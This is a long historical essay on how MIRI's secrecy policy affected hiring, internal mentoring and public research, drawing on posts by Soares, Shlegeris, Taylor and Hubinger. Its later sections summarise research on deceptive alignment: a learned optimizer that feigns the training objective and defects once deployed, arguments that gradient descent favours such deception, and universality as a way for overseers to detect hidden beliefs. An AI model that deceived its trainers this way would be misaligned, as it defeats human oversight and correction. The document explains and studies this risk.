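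The organisers had reasons to use the workshops for more than quick assessment. Many graduates attended several, months apart, and went back to their jobs or studies in between. The organisers described this as a slow acculturation, in which participants got used to thinking about the danger from AI without losing their common sense. Kmett had attended eight or ten workshops, partly to learn how to talk about AI safety with the mathematicians and programmers he knew. Someone who came back several times could absorb some of how MIRI's staff reasoned, and the staff could watch him do it. Milchior had already applied for a position when he attended his only workshop, so he was assessed before the acculturation had properly begun.

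### A second application

Viktoriya, an engineer then living in Russia, described a different experience in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*. She applied in late February 2020 and took the same quiz. Shlegeris turned her down but sent a list of tasks she could do to change his mind. She worked through eight chapters of exercises in Lean, another language for checking proofs, and by her account he was impressed. Two months later he told her that MIRI had stopped hiring because of the pandemic and that he would contact her when it started again. She never heard from him about it. A former employee commented that MIRI had kept a list of applications but did not check whether applicants were being overlooked.

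When Viktoriya asked about this in *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* (2021), Salamon replied that MIRI was hiring less during the pandemic because new people had often started with in-person internships. It was still filling a few specialised jobs, particularly remote ones. Some research programmes had also stopped expanding while their leaders reconsidered their direction. The pandemic, this change of plan and ordinary disorganisation account for most of what happened to Viktoriya, but secrecy made it harder for her to interpret the silence. She remarked that because MIRI was not publishing research, outsiders had to judge it by things like whether its website was up to date, and the job advertisements were not. She eventually concluded that MIRI no longer needed programmers and had used the pandemic as an excuse.

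### What the hiring figures can show

MIRI clearly could still recruit, as its research team nearly doubled in two years. By its 2019 fundraiser the team had grown by eight, close to the goal of about ten, and a ninth recruit was due in February 2020, which would bring the total to 20. The count included one person on a six-month trial. MIRI planned to add about ten more people by the end of 2021, and its 2020 budget was about $6.8 million, up from around $6 million.

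In November 2018, Shlegeris wrote that MIRI would hire dozens of engineers if it could, but would more likely hire about ten over the next year. A year later, someone in his question session pointed out that only two seemed to have joined. Shlegeris answered that the real number was around five, some of whom MIRI had not announced yet, so he had been wrong by a factor of two.

He gave several reasons, speaking only for himself, and secrecy was not among them. He had come to think that MIRI needed to be pickier about technical ability, because small differences in competence led to large differences in output in such abstract work. MIRI used programming techniques that made good engineers more productive but were hard for others to learn. He also wanted to be more confident that a recruit would do well with little supervision. The process was also slow because MIRI often wanted to get to know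 people fairly well, through internships or trials, before offering them permanent jobs.

These reasons are hard to reconcile with Soares's hope that good engineers could contribute without a very close match in taste. According to Shlegeris, MIRI's engineers had to decide for themselves what to work on and how, because it had few managers. They therefore needed a good understanding of everything MIRI was doing and how their work fitted in, which is close to requiring research taste. Shlegeris thought that with more managers MIRI might be able to hire people who were excellent in other ways. By his account, the shortage of engineers came more from how MIRI organised its work than from secrecy.

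Secrecy may still have contributed, though he did not list it. Shlegeris believed that many people who would suit MIRI did not realise it, and offered to tell anyone who emailed him whether they might fit. Before the policy, such people could have found out for themselves by trying one of MIRI's current problems. A group that keeps secrets also has a reason to get to know recruits well before hiring them. But Shlegeris did not say that this was why MIRI was slow, and a small research group without secrets might be just as careful.

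Shlegeris did discuss secrecy when another reader asked whether the lack of outside criticism would make MIRI's research worse. He worried very little about losing comments from people who would not have engaged deeply with the work anyway. He was more concerned that extremely engaged outsiders could contribute less. He quoted Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had found that most of the valuable criticism of GiveWell's work came from a small number of well-informed people. Shlegeris was concerned with research quality, but such people were also natural candidates for jobs at MIRI, so a policy that limited their involvement could also make recruitment harder.

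We cannot measure that loss from the hiring figures, because nobody knows how many people MIRI would have hired without the policy. The goal of ten is a poor baseline because MIRI set it in late 2017, when it was already withholding results and expected to continue. Coming close to it shows only that recruiting went about as well as MIRI had planned while expecting some secrecy. Comparing the team with its earlier size does not help much either. Between 2017 and 2019 MIRI had more money, started AIRCS and widened its search to software engineers, and any of these changes could have hidden a substantial loss from secrecy.

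The four recent recruits named in MIRI's fundraiser already had some connection to AI research or its risks. Jeremy Schlatter had been a software engineer at Google and OpenAI, and Rafe Kennedy had been an independent researcher on existential risk. Seraphina Nix was finishing a mathematics degree and had done research on deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error. Evan Hubinger had co-written an influential alignment paper and planned to go on working in public. Four people are too few to prove much, but their backgrounds are more consistent with Donald Hobson's worry that secrecy would make it harder for strangers to reach MIRI than with the hope of recruiting engineers from anywhere. And since Hubinger and Kmett did much of their work in the open, MIRI persuaded fewer people to join research they could not see than the team's growth suggests.

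By the end of 2019, 12 AIRCS graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR believed the workshops had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of these decisions. Three of the 12 had since left their positions. MIRI had hired six graduates, who would account for most of its growth if MIRI and CFAR were counting the same people. At about nine workshops a year with 15 participants each, roughly one workshop place in 40 led to a job at MIRI, though some people attended more than once and CFAR expected more hires.

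CFAR did not claim much precision for its causal estimate, admitting that neither its staff nor the participants could predict well what would have happened if they had never met. The people most interested in AI safety were also the most likely to come to an AIRCS workshop, and some would have entered the field without one. CFAR was also estimating only the effect of the workshops, which could have brought in several researchers while secrecy deterred just as many from applying.

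MIRI published no data on how many candidates lost interest when they learned how little it could tell them, why people rejected its offers, or how engineers on private projects compared with recruits of similar ability who worked in public. It could have collected this information, which would have been more useful than the existing records.

Even people who knew MIRI well struggled to explain why it had trouble hiring. In a later discussion under the LessWrong post *Have You Tried Hiring People?*, one critic complained that MIRI did not act like an organisation that had plenty of money and was desperate to turn it into research. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, was sure that MIRI was such an organisation, but called the reason for its hiring trouble a mystery. He guessed that MIRI had already tried the obvious remedies, and recalled that it had once paid accomplished academics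 to engage with its work.

### Recruiting for published work

MIRI now recruits for a different kind of research. Its technical governance team studies the limitations of proposed AI safety policies and technical ways to improve international coordination. It also advises governments and responds to their requests for comments on regulation. In an advertisement for the team, MIRI referred applicants to its published papers and a 2025 research agenda describing the kinds of project it wanted to do next. Another advertisement, *Technical Governance Researcher*, asked for experience in areas such as public policy or computing hardware governance, or for strong generalists who had, for example, already produced good AI safety research.

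People considering applying can read MIRI's governance papers, decide whether they agree, and get a fair idea of what they would be doing. They can also show MIRI their own research on the same questions, much as outsiders could in 2015. Governance research is useless unless officials and other researchers can read it, so MIRI would have had to publish it under almost any policy. Its publication does not show that MIRI has changed its mind about keeping alignment research private.

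## Learning from colleagues inside MIRI

People who joined MIRI without having seen its private research could expect to see it once they arrived. How much they then learned depended on whether colleagues could talk freely to each other. Soares argued in 2018 that secrecy made such conversations easier, but Jessica Taylor, a researcher who had left in 2017, remembered a rule that hindered them.

### Closed rooms and retreats

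Before it announced the policy, MIRI tried secrecy on a small scale. It set up retreats and rooms where everyone understood that they would not share ideas outside, except perhaps after what Soares called "some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. Researchers reported that they thought more freely there and their brainstorming went further and wider.

Soares said that fear of helping others build more powerful AI made researchers, himself included, flinch away from ideas before they had worked out whether they were dangerous. Someone who looks only for ideas that are fine to share with everybody has to ignore those that are only probably safe, and Soares suspected that these included most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for. Working in private also freed people from wondering how their work would look to others, though he considered this a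 minor benefit.

He was explaining how secrecy could speed up research, but the same conditions might help a junior researcher learn. Someone in the room hears a senior colleague's rough ideas and sees which ones he drops. Outsiders got less than this even from the partial results on MIRI's old research forum, because researchers had already decided those results were worth posting.

All of this rests on what researchers said about themselves. They knew their own inhibitions best, so we should probably believe that they felt freer. But Soares did not say how many of them reported this, or compare closed retreats with open ones of the same length. A few days away from the office with able colleagues may loosen people's thinking whatever the rule on sharing. We also don't know from the reports whether anyone's judgement improved, or who was allowed into the rooms and so had the chance to learn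 there.

### Working in Berkeley

Soares gave no reason why people on the private projects had to work in Berkeley, though MIRI helped them to move there. The requirement is consistent with Collins's finding that laser builders needed personal contact. Soares described this kind of learning among people who ended up agreeing with MIRI. Many had at first thought its views weird or wrong, and changed their minds after the views had been "slowly rubbing off on them" for months or years. He suggested reading, workshops, or spending time with people in or near MIRI.

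Soares also acknowledged that people might change their minds because they had been "tricked by false-but-compelling ideas". Newcomers who spend most of their time with one group will find it hard to tell whether this has happened to them. Secrecy makes it even harder, because fewer outsiders can point out the group's mistakes.

Engineers could check some of their work without relying on colleagues. Soares listed clear feedback among the attractions of the job, since an engineer could see whether he had a proof, or whether his code passed a type checker, a program that finds certain inconsistencies before the code runs. But he still needed his own taste or a colleague's to judge whether a program was worth writing.

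Buck Shlegeris's experience suggests that people can learn things from contact with researchers that they don't learn from reading. Before he joined MIRI, he read a lot of online material to work out whether its approach to alignment was good, and later thought he had done a pretty bad job of it. When MIRI offered him a position, he chose a month's trial with Paul Christiano at OpenAI instead, mostly to find out how Christiano and his colleagues thought about AI safety. He wasn't great at the work but said he learned a lot. His experience supports MIRI's preference for working in person, but it doesn't show how well MIRI taught, because the trial was at OpenAI.

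### Jessica Taylor's account

Taylor finished a master's degree at Stanford and chose MIRI in 2015 over a job in machine learning research at Google. Four years after leaving, she described her time there in a LessWrong post, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). She found the work very fun at first. She had joined partly to work with smart, ambitious people, and research at MIRI turned the conversations she enjoyed into rigorous mathematics. She did some of her best research there, including work on logical induction, and described most of the people she had dealt with as "colleagues who I learned from".

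She remembered MIRI becoming very secretive around 2017, as its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. Many researchers were working on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told her and others not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone might have to reveal that he was on a secret project. They were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

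MIRI (2017) announced in its July newsletter that Taylor and another researcher, Patrick LaVictoire, had left and that four new full-time researchers had joined. Soares announced the nondisclosure policy 16 months later, so Taylor never worked under it. But her memory fits MIRI's own reports that staff began withholding more of their results in early 2017. She was therefore describing the first months of the transition, when MIRI may still have been working out its rules.

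In a second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), she gave an example of how secrecy affected the guidance she received. An "infohazard" is information that could do harm if it spreads. Taylor recalled an exchange which implied that MIRI already knew of a working design for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human abilities across most tasks, and that she could come up with one at short notice just by thinking about it. Nobody gave her any hints. A commenter quoted an earlier wording, in which she wrote that MIRI claimed to know of a design. The later version says only that the exchange implied this, so it is unclear what anyone told her.

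Setting a student a hard problem without hints can teach well, provided the teacher later discusses the attempt. If Taylor understood the exchange correctly, nobody could discuss the attempt fully without revealing what MIRI knew. She also pointed out that the security rules hid the information she needed to judge whether they were necessary. Polanyi's apprentice also has to trust his master before he understands the reasons, but he can expect to understand them eventually.

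Taylor disagreed with MIRI's leaders about security and about how soon human-level AI was likely to arrive. By her account, people tried hard to change her mind and told her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. She was discouraged from publishing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that a real discussion of the subject could make it arrive sooner. A junior researcher can learn a lot from arguing with senior ones, but she learns less if she believes that arguing is dangerous.

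### How far to trust the account

Taylor was writing from memory about a place she had left in disagreement. She also had a psychotic episode in October 2017, a few months after leaving, and believes that MIRI's security policies contributed to it. A psychiatrist who commented on the first post blamed other influences, and this dispute took up much of the discussion. Resolving it would not establish whether MIRI had a rule against asking colleagues about their work.

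Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. He praised her research and was sorry that her time at MIRI had ended badly. But he recognised some of the conversations she described and felt she had misunderstood him. For instance, when he talked about what "we" must do to prevent a catastrophe, he had meant humanity, but she seemed to have thought he meant MIRI. He remembered regular miscommunications like this before she left.

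This is a reason to be careful with her reports of what people meant, such as the exchange about a working design, but a plain instruction not to ask colleagues about their projects is harder to misunderstand. Soares did not mention the rule in his comment, but he wanted to keep the comment short because he worried that criticism from a former employer would discourage people from speaking out. Commenters mostly argued about whether the rule was sensible, not whether it had existed.

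### The argument over the rule

One reader could understand keeping ideas about general AI off the internet but called secrecy among colleagues "nuts". The reader argued that MIRI had presumably hired people who understood the danger. If MIRI wanted them to have an advantage over the rest of the world, they needed to be as productive as possible, which meant talking to each other without going through an authority.

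Others replied that military and intelligence organisations routinely keep secrets from trusted staff. Under a "need-to-know" rule, people receive only the information their work requires. Since anyone may slip occasionally, the rule limits how much each person can give away. Some government employees are not even allowed to admit that a project exists. The first reader then conceded that he had not given much careful thought to how organisations should be designed.

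Conjecture, an alignment start-up that later published its own secrecy rules, made the same point with arithmetic. If each of 30 employees has a 95 percent chance of keeping every secret, and they leak independently, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.95 to the 30th power, or about 21 percent. On the same assumptions, the chance would be 57 percent for the roughly 11 researchers MIRI had in late 2017, and 86 percent if only three people knew a secret.

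Another commenter suggested that an organisation may need such rules before it has much to hide, because by the time it knows it has a dangerous secret, people may already have talked. On this view, the secrecy Taylor saw could have been sensible even if none of MIRI's projects was yet dangerous.

Taylor accepted that some secrecy between coworkers could be reasonable, including about which secret projects existed. But she objected that a ban on asking questions concealed only who was working on one, and she did not think anybody could learn much about AI from that. A spy could note which researchers had started keeping secrets at the same time, but would learn more by reading AI papers. MIRI could have let people say they were on a secret project without saying which. When someone suggested that many researchers might prefer to say nothing, so they didn't have to keep track of what they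 were allowed to say, she answered that the rule had been mandatory.

She seems to be right about this. Conjecture's otherwise strict policy included almost exactly the rule she proposed, which let employees disclose that they were working on something secret, but nothing more. She also infers that MIRI's rule was so poor that it probably had another motive, such as controlling people by isolating them. This inference is much weaker, because a small nonprofit writing its first security rules could easily write a bad one.

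### Need-to-know rules and mentoring

A ban on publication alone would let a new researcher ask colleagues about any of their work, but a need-to-know rule limits him to projects he has joined. He may therefore not learn which of his colleagues' attempts failed, why they chose their problems, or all their reasons for criticising his work.

A mathematician who joined MIRI in mid-2017 to work on agent foundations could have read the published papers and discussed them with others on the same topic. But if a senior colleague had recently moved to something new, the newcomer could not have asked what it was or why it looked more promising. He would have missed one of his best chances to learn research taste, because an experienced researcher reveals a good deal about his judgement when he changes direction.

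An executive who puts people in touch could make up for some of this, but only when he can see that their projects are related. Soares gave an example of a connection that would have been hard to foresee. While working mainly on the new research directions, he "stumbled across" a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, an older question about how an agent can trust successors that reason as it does. He could notice the link because he had worked on both subjects. Under the rule Taylor described, two researchers who each knew one of the subjects might never have talked about them and found it.

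Conjecture acknowledged this drawback in its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, writing that asking many people about your work "helps a lot" and that almost all ideas are useful mainly as input to other people's thinking. The policy gave one person access to every secret and private project. A reader warned that someone with so much power over projects, but without constant contact with them, tends to slow everything down.

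A large weapons laboratory can divide its staff into many projects and still leave an apprentice several experienced people to learn from. If MIRI divided 11 researchers the same way, a newcomer might have only one or two.

Need-to-know rules may have one advantage for recruiting. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that if everyone in an organisation shares every secret, everyone has to trust each new employee. If secrets were divided by project, an engineer might need the trust of only one researcher. MIRI could have hired more people this way, though each would have learned less. The commenter still thought that openness among colleagues was probably better on balance.

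### After 2017

The policy Soares announced in 2018 was meant to make it easier to share ideas inside MIRI, whereas the rule Taylor remembered made it harder. In 2019 Soares added that the policy was there to enable researchers, not to annoy them. He did not say whether MIRI had dropped the earlier rule by then or still kept some projects from some of its staff.

Staff comments from 2019 suggest that colleagues could talk more freely by then. Shlegeris expected MIRI's engineers to gain a broad understanding of its work, which would have been very hard if they were forbidden to ask about each other's projects. Edward Kmett occasionally helped with private projects, which is also consistent with free conversation, though an executive could have called him in when a project needed an expert.

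Neither man was writing about how MIRI trained people, and few of the engineers who joined after Taylor left have publicly described what they learned from their colleagues. Taylor's account is more detailed, but Taylor left before most of those engineers arrived. The account is better evidence of how secrecy could interfere with mentoring inside MIRI than of how often it did after 2018.

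## Evan Hubinger's public research and mentoring

Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI in late 2019, could tell anyone what he was working on because MIRI had agreed to exempt his research from the nondisclosure policy. Jessica Taylor, by contrast, remembered being told not to ask colleagues what they were working on. Within about a year of joining, Hubinger was mentoring two newcomers to AI safety. He differed from his colleagues in other ways too, so his case alone doesn't establish that the exemption made the mentoring possible.

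### The agreement with MIRI

Hubinger had just finished an internship with Paul Christiano at OpenAI when he wrote *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (Hubinger, 2019). He expected MIRI to be the easiest place to continue his research, and said his beliefs about AI safety had not changed. He had discussed nondisclosure with MIRI, and "we agreed that my research agenda is a reasonable exception". MIRI's default was not to publish, but he would try to publish anything that he didn't think posed a meaningful risk, after checking his results for possible harm.

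Hubinger wanted to share his research because he believed strongly in working with other AI safety researchers and the machine learning community. He planned to keep collaborating with people at OpenAI, DeepMind and several other institutions, and gave his email address for anyone who wanted to work with him. He did not say whether he would have turned MIRI down without the exemption.

Soares replied in a comment that if all the researchers involved in a programme thought it should obviously be public, then it should be, and that this didn't require "a bunch of bureaucracy". He also predicted that researchers who felt partly uneasy about publishing would benefit greatly from a nondisclosure policy. He expected many people in machine learning to call a result obviously safe when the evidence didn't justify it, because they rarely treated secrecy as a real option and had many incentives to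 publish. He wanted to spare MIRI's researchers the pressure to decide too early, not to override conclusions they had thought through.

This test is milder than the 2018 one, which required a specific benefit to safety. Now the researchers' judgement was enough, though they all had to agree. Agreement is easier to get for someone who arrives with his own research agenda than for an engineer who joins an existing private project. Hubinger also settled the matter before he started, when he had no secret work to separate from his own.

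Another commenter quoted advice he had given a friend who was planning a career in alignment: "Do not accept secrets lightly." He warned that people who accept the wrong secret may find it too much effort to talk to outsiders without letting something slip, and may not be allowed to give the true reasons for their beliefs. That would be a serious handicap for a mentor. The exemption covered Hubinger's own research, so it would not have prevented these problems if colleagues told him about their work.

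### *Risks from Learned Optimization*

Hubinger came to alignment research through MIRI's own programmes. He said in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals* (2020) that he met MIRI staff at a conference while running the effective altruism club at Harvey Mudd College. They invited him to do a programming internship because he had written Coconut, a functional programming language. During the internship he attended the Summer Fellows Program, where people were discussing what were then called "optimization daemons", and he and some other participants decided to study the problem. Michael, who interviewed Hubinger for another podcast, remembered that the group was writing its paper just after the 2018 programme.

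Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues finished *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* in June 2019, about seven months after Soares announced the nondisclosure policy. They had financial support from MIRI, and Scott Garrabrant was one of the five authors. They thanked more than a dozen people for comments on drafts, including Christiano and other researchers outside MIRI.

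The paper is about AI systems that acquire goals their designers did not choose. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches for parameters that make a neural network perform well. The network itself usually does its task without searching. But planning may be the best way to do some tasks, so gradient descent could produce a network that is also an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they gave as the opposite of "meta".

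Programmers choose the training objective, but they do not directly choose the objective that a mesa-optimizer uses. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a system trained to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. If every door in training is red, a system whose objective is to reach doors will score the same as one whose objective is to reach red things. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second system may skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door. "Inner alignment" is the problem of making the learned objective match the training objective. "Outer alignment" is the more familiar problem of choosing a training objective that matches what the programmers want.

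Evolution was another example. It selected people for passing on their genes, but people pursue goals of their own, and some decide not to have children. "Risks from Learned Optimization" presented this only as an evocative analogy, which its authors did not expect to survive close scrutiny. The paper also stated that researchers understood very little about when training would produce mesa-optimizers.

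The most worrying case in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to its own goal. It may behave well throughout training and then stop once its designers deploy it.

In its 2019 fundraiser, MIRI said work on the paper had "significantly clarified our own thinking" and had informed part of Garrabrant and Demski's introduction to embedded agency. Garrabrant thought the paper and the introduction were comparably important as explanations of the main difficulties in alignment. MIRI was also "extremely happy" about the conversations and research the paper had prompted elsewhere, though it gave no examples. Soares had argued a year earlier that outsiders gained little from MIRI's papers, but this one seems to have been an exception, perhaps because it set out to explain a confusion in terms that machine learning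 researchers already used.

### Adam Shimi and Mark Xu

In the end-of-year update from MIRI (2020), Hubinger wrote that he had started mentoring Adam Shimi and Mark Xu and was helping them begin work in AI safety. He named one post by each as a concrete result. In both posts, a beginner tried to explain a difficult idea that someone else had developed.

Shimi's post *Universality Unwrapped* appeared in August 2020 and explained Christiano's idea of universality. When one AI system oversees another, the overseer is universal with respect to the other system if it understands everything that system can reasonably be said to believe, including anything that system hides. Such an overseer could spot deception. Christiano had proposed a partial definition, in which an observer compares the two systems and trusts the overseer's predictions more. Shimi thought hardly anybody discussed the idea because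 Christiano's original post was so dense.

Shimi explained how he had at first misunderstood the definition himself. He worried that a definition based on an observer's trust would let people ignore any danger they were too ignorant to see. Hubinger reminded him of a much stronger requirement, that the observer must keep trusting the overseer whatever finite information the observer receives about the two systems' beliefs. Christiano corrected another mistake in Shimi's first draft. Few accounts of mentoring at MIRI show so clearly what a mentor's criticism changed. Shimi could get criticism from both men because everything they discussed was public.

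*Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (Xu, 2020) examined whether stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, tends to produce deceptive systems. Xu imagined a student at an etiquette school who cares only about eating sweets. The school punishes him for it, so he pretends to care about manners until he graduates.

Xu then compared the kinds of AI system that would do perfectly in training. Very few have exactly the intended goal, and few reliably aim at whatever the intended goal turns out to be. But systems with many other goals could also do well, since each would have a reason to behave until training ended. A system picked at random from all those that succeed would therefore probably be deceptive. Buck Shlegeris contributed an analogy in which Jesus shares God's values, Martin Luther studies the Bible to learn what they are, and Blaise Pascal obeys because he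 wants to go to heaven. Anyone who shared Pascal's beliefs could obey for the same reason.

Gradient descent does not pick at random, so Xu also considered the order in which a system learns things. If its goal already gives the right answer in 99 percent of cases, correcting it further brings little improvement. Meanwhile the system keeps learning about the world, and may understand its own training well enough to deceive before its goal is right. Xu listed several ways this argument could be wrong. Designers might keep finding cases that expose the faulty goal, for example, or the system might care only about its current training episode and gain nothing by waiting.

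He said that very little of this was original and credited the 2019 paper, the podcast and his conversations with Hubinger. His own part was to flesh out the arguments and construct examples. This is a useful exercise for an apprentice because he has to find the steps his mentor left out. The mentor can also tell from the examples whether the apprentice has understood.

Publication also exposed the argument to people who disagreed with it. Wheaton agreed in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that the order of learning was crucial, but thought the dangerous orders were unlikely. Hubinger's students could weigh such objections, whereas a newcomer to a private project would have heard only the ones their colleagues thought of.

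### What they did next

Shimi had a doctorate and was moving from theoretical computer science to AI research. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021) lists a $60,000 grant for a year of independent work, which Shimi planned to do with Hubinger. Hubinger took no part in the vote or the final discussion on the grant.

Xu joined the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. In 2022 Xu published advice on how to do theoretical research, and so began passing on research taste himself. In 2024 the centre published a post that used backdoors, hidden flaws that someone plants in a system, as an analogy for deceptive alignment, so Xu was still close to the subject of his first post.

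Hubinger soon had many more students. In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a trial of the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), with Hubinger as the only mentor. The organisers found candidates through an introductory course on AI safety, interviewed them, and paid them for ten hours a week over six weeks. The scholars worked through Hubinger's reading list, then each chose one of the posts he had selected and wrote a piece explaining and expanding on it. He judged the results and decided who could go on to two months of original research on problems from his own list.

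This turned Shimi and Xu's exercise into a course. One of the first posts from the course, *Universality and the “Filter”* (2021), returned to universality. The final stage also resembled the old open-problem route into MIRI. Hubinger could offer that route because he could publish his list of problems.

In summer 2022, Hubinger was one of six MATS mentors. SERI (2022) listed 17 mentors for the winter programme. By then he was also giving a talk on deceptive alignment to MATS scholars and to researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research.

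Hubinger moved to Anthropic in January 2023. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2023), he said he had nothing against MIRI and wanted to be closer to current AI models. When asked for criticism, he said he thought MIRI's hiring bar was too high and wished it would hire more researchers. He did not mention secrecy. In the same post he praised Anthropic for doing research that made its models more capable without publishing it, so he did not think all research should be published.

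By December 2024 Hubinger was leading Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, according to *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Filan, 2024). Model organisms are AI models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. Some of this work tests for the kind of deception he had described in 2019.

### How much the exemption explains

The exemption helped Xu, whose post contained arguments he had heard from Hubinger in conversation. Under the usual rule, someone at MIRI would have had to decide explicitly to release those arguments. The rule would also have made MATS harder to run, since its scholars published their work on Hubinger's problems and readers commented on it.

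Shimi's post is weaker evidence because Christiano had already published the idea, so a MIRI researcher with a private agenda could have given Shimi the same help. The list of MATS mentors for winter 2022 includes Soares, who wrote the nondisclosure policy and had led private research. This shows that a researcher with secrets could take students, but not that Soares could have mentored as freely in 2019, because by winter 2022 he had largely given up on the private research.

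Hubinger's research topic probably attracted more students than MIRI's other research would have, regardless of the rules on publication. He worked on what Christiano calls prosaic alignment, which assumes that advanced AI will resemble current machine learning. A student who knew how neural networks learn could understand the maze example in a few minutes, and could hope to use their training later at OpenAI, DeepMind or a university. Training for MIRI's private programme would probably have been less useful elsewhere.

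He also seems to have been unusually willing to teach. He had run a student club, he invited strangers to write to him before he started at MIRI, and he took on every scholar in the MATS trial. Someone less interested in newcomers could have had the same exemption and mentored nobody. We can't tell from one person's history how much of the mentoring came from his temperament.

Hubinger was also probably not passing on MIRI's research taste. In 2020 he told the Future of Life Institute that his view was "pretty distinct" from that of many people at MIRI, and that Christiano had influenced it. He agreed with them that inner alignment was the main obstacle to making ordinary machine learning safe. But many of them concluded they should look for another way to build AI, while he hoped to solve the problem within machine learning. In the same update that mentioned Shimi and Xu, MIRI warned that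 its public work did not represent its research as a whole, and said its leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals. Hubinger's students could learn from him why MIRI was worried about machine learning, but not how its leaders chose what to try instead.

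## The agent foundations work that stayed public

Students who wanted to learn MIRI's older mathematical research had more public material to study than engineers applying to its private projects. Between 2018 and 2020, MIRI's researchers published a new introduction to agent foundations, a set of exercises, advice on how to do research, and two new mathematical theories. Newcomers could also meet some of these researchers at the Summer Fellows Program.

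### Problems, exercises and a method

"Embedded Agency", the 2018 introduction by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, mainly gives learners problems to work on. It presents the old research agenda as several ways of attacking one difficulty: nobody knows how to describe good reasoning and decision-making for an agent inside its own environment. In March 2018 Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, had predicted how much progress MIRI would make on each part. He later scored the published work against his predictions, and MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) gives both sets of figures. On his scale, 1 means limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

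| Part of "Embedded Agency" | What it asks | Predicted | Published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision theory | How should an agent choose when it is part of the world it reasons about? | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | How can it model a world larger than itself? | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | How can it hand its goals to a more capable successor? | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | How can it stop its own parts from working against it? | 2 | 2 |

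MIRI explained that it had kept a larger share of its research private in 2018 than Garrabrant expected, and that the scores did not measure its overall progress. So a student who saw a 1 for world-models could not tell whether the problem had turned out to be hard or MIRI had kept its best results private. MIRI found it too difficult to foresee what it would disclose in 2019, so it made no predictions for that year. Students lost a clue to where an experienced researcher expected progress.

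The review does contain some frank judgements of MIRI's own results. Logical induction does not work by the usual Bayesian method, in which a reasoner starts with a prior (a set of initial probabilities) and updates it on evidence. Two MIRI researchers, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, forced it into that form by constructing a prior that trusts whatever a logical inductor believes. MIRI commented that this was "arguably cheating" and might bring no new advantages. A student can learn from such a comment why a correct result may still disappoint the people who found it. However, MIRI had not yet written up the result.

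Garrabrant's fixed point exercises are an easier place to start. A fixed point of a function *f* is an input *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *x*. Such points matter to agents that reason about themselves. For example, if a forecast affects the event it predicts, the forecaster can be right only by finding a forecast that stays true after people hear it. The sequence *Fixed Points* has about 30 exercises and examples of how researchers have used fixed point theorems in agent foundations. Garrabrant posted the first exercises on 17 November 2018, according to LessWrong's *Fixed Point Theorems*, five days before Soares announced the nondisclosure policy.

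He said the exercises were not directly connected to AI safety and required little mathematics beyond first courses in subjects such as logic and topology. Participants in the summer programme had tried them and found errors. Learners can check their understanding by comparing their solutions with other people's, which is rarely possible in this field. But the exercises give them little practice in choosing their own problems.

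MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* addresses that choice. MIRI wrote it for MIRIx groups, local groups that wanted to work on open problems and got help from MIRI with basic expenses. The guide encourages newcomers to ask "What are my questions in this field?" rather than what the field's open questions are. It advises them to list what confuses them, pick the question that interests them most, and keep clarifying it until they have a claim that is definitely true or false. It also advises them to read papers when their own questions require it, rather than study everything already known before trying to contribute.

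For groups, the guide recommends conversations mainly between two people. One tries to convey an idea, and the other restates it, takes notes, and checks at least two interpretations. The listener looks for the intuition behind a faulty claim and holds back criticism until the idea is clear. MIRI said its own progress often came from this kind of research. The guide puts in writing some of what a visitor might otherwise have learned only by sitting in on a conversation.

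This method does not require access to MIRI's results, so it is well suited to outsiders when a nondisclosure policy is in force, though the guide does not give secrecy as a reason for it. Its authors did not want MIRI to become "the bottleneck or authority" on how people thought about these problems. They compared the work to lifting an iron cube a metre across, which would take about 150 people, although only ten can stand around it. They thought local groups would make room for more people to work on the problems.

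But a local group can also develop bad taste. The guide tells members to follow their own interest, but if none of them has done successful research, they may not notice when an interesting question leads nowhere. Soares's 2015 reading guide at least directed students to the problems MIRI was working on.

### Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism

In its end-of-2020 update, MIRI called Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's work on infra-Bayesianism its most interesting public research of the year. Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel.

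Cartesian frames replace a standard picture in which an agent and its environment are separate and exchange inputs and outputs through a fixed channel. A frame consists of a set of choices for the agent, another for the environment, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair of choices. People can divide the same world in several ways, for example by treating either a company or one of its employees as the agent. Garrabrant's theory describes how such frames relate to each other. Learners can study its worked-out definitions and find suggestions for further work in the last post of the sequence.

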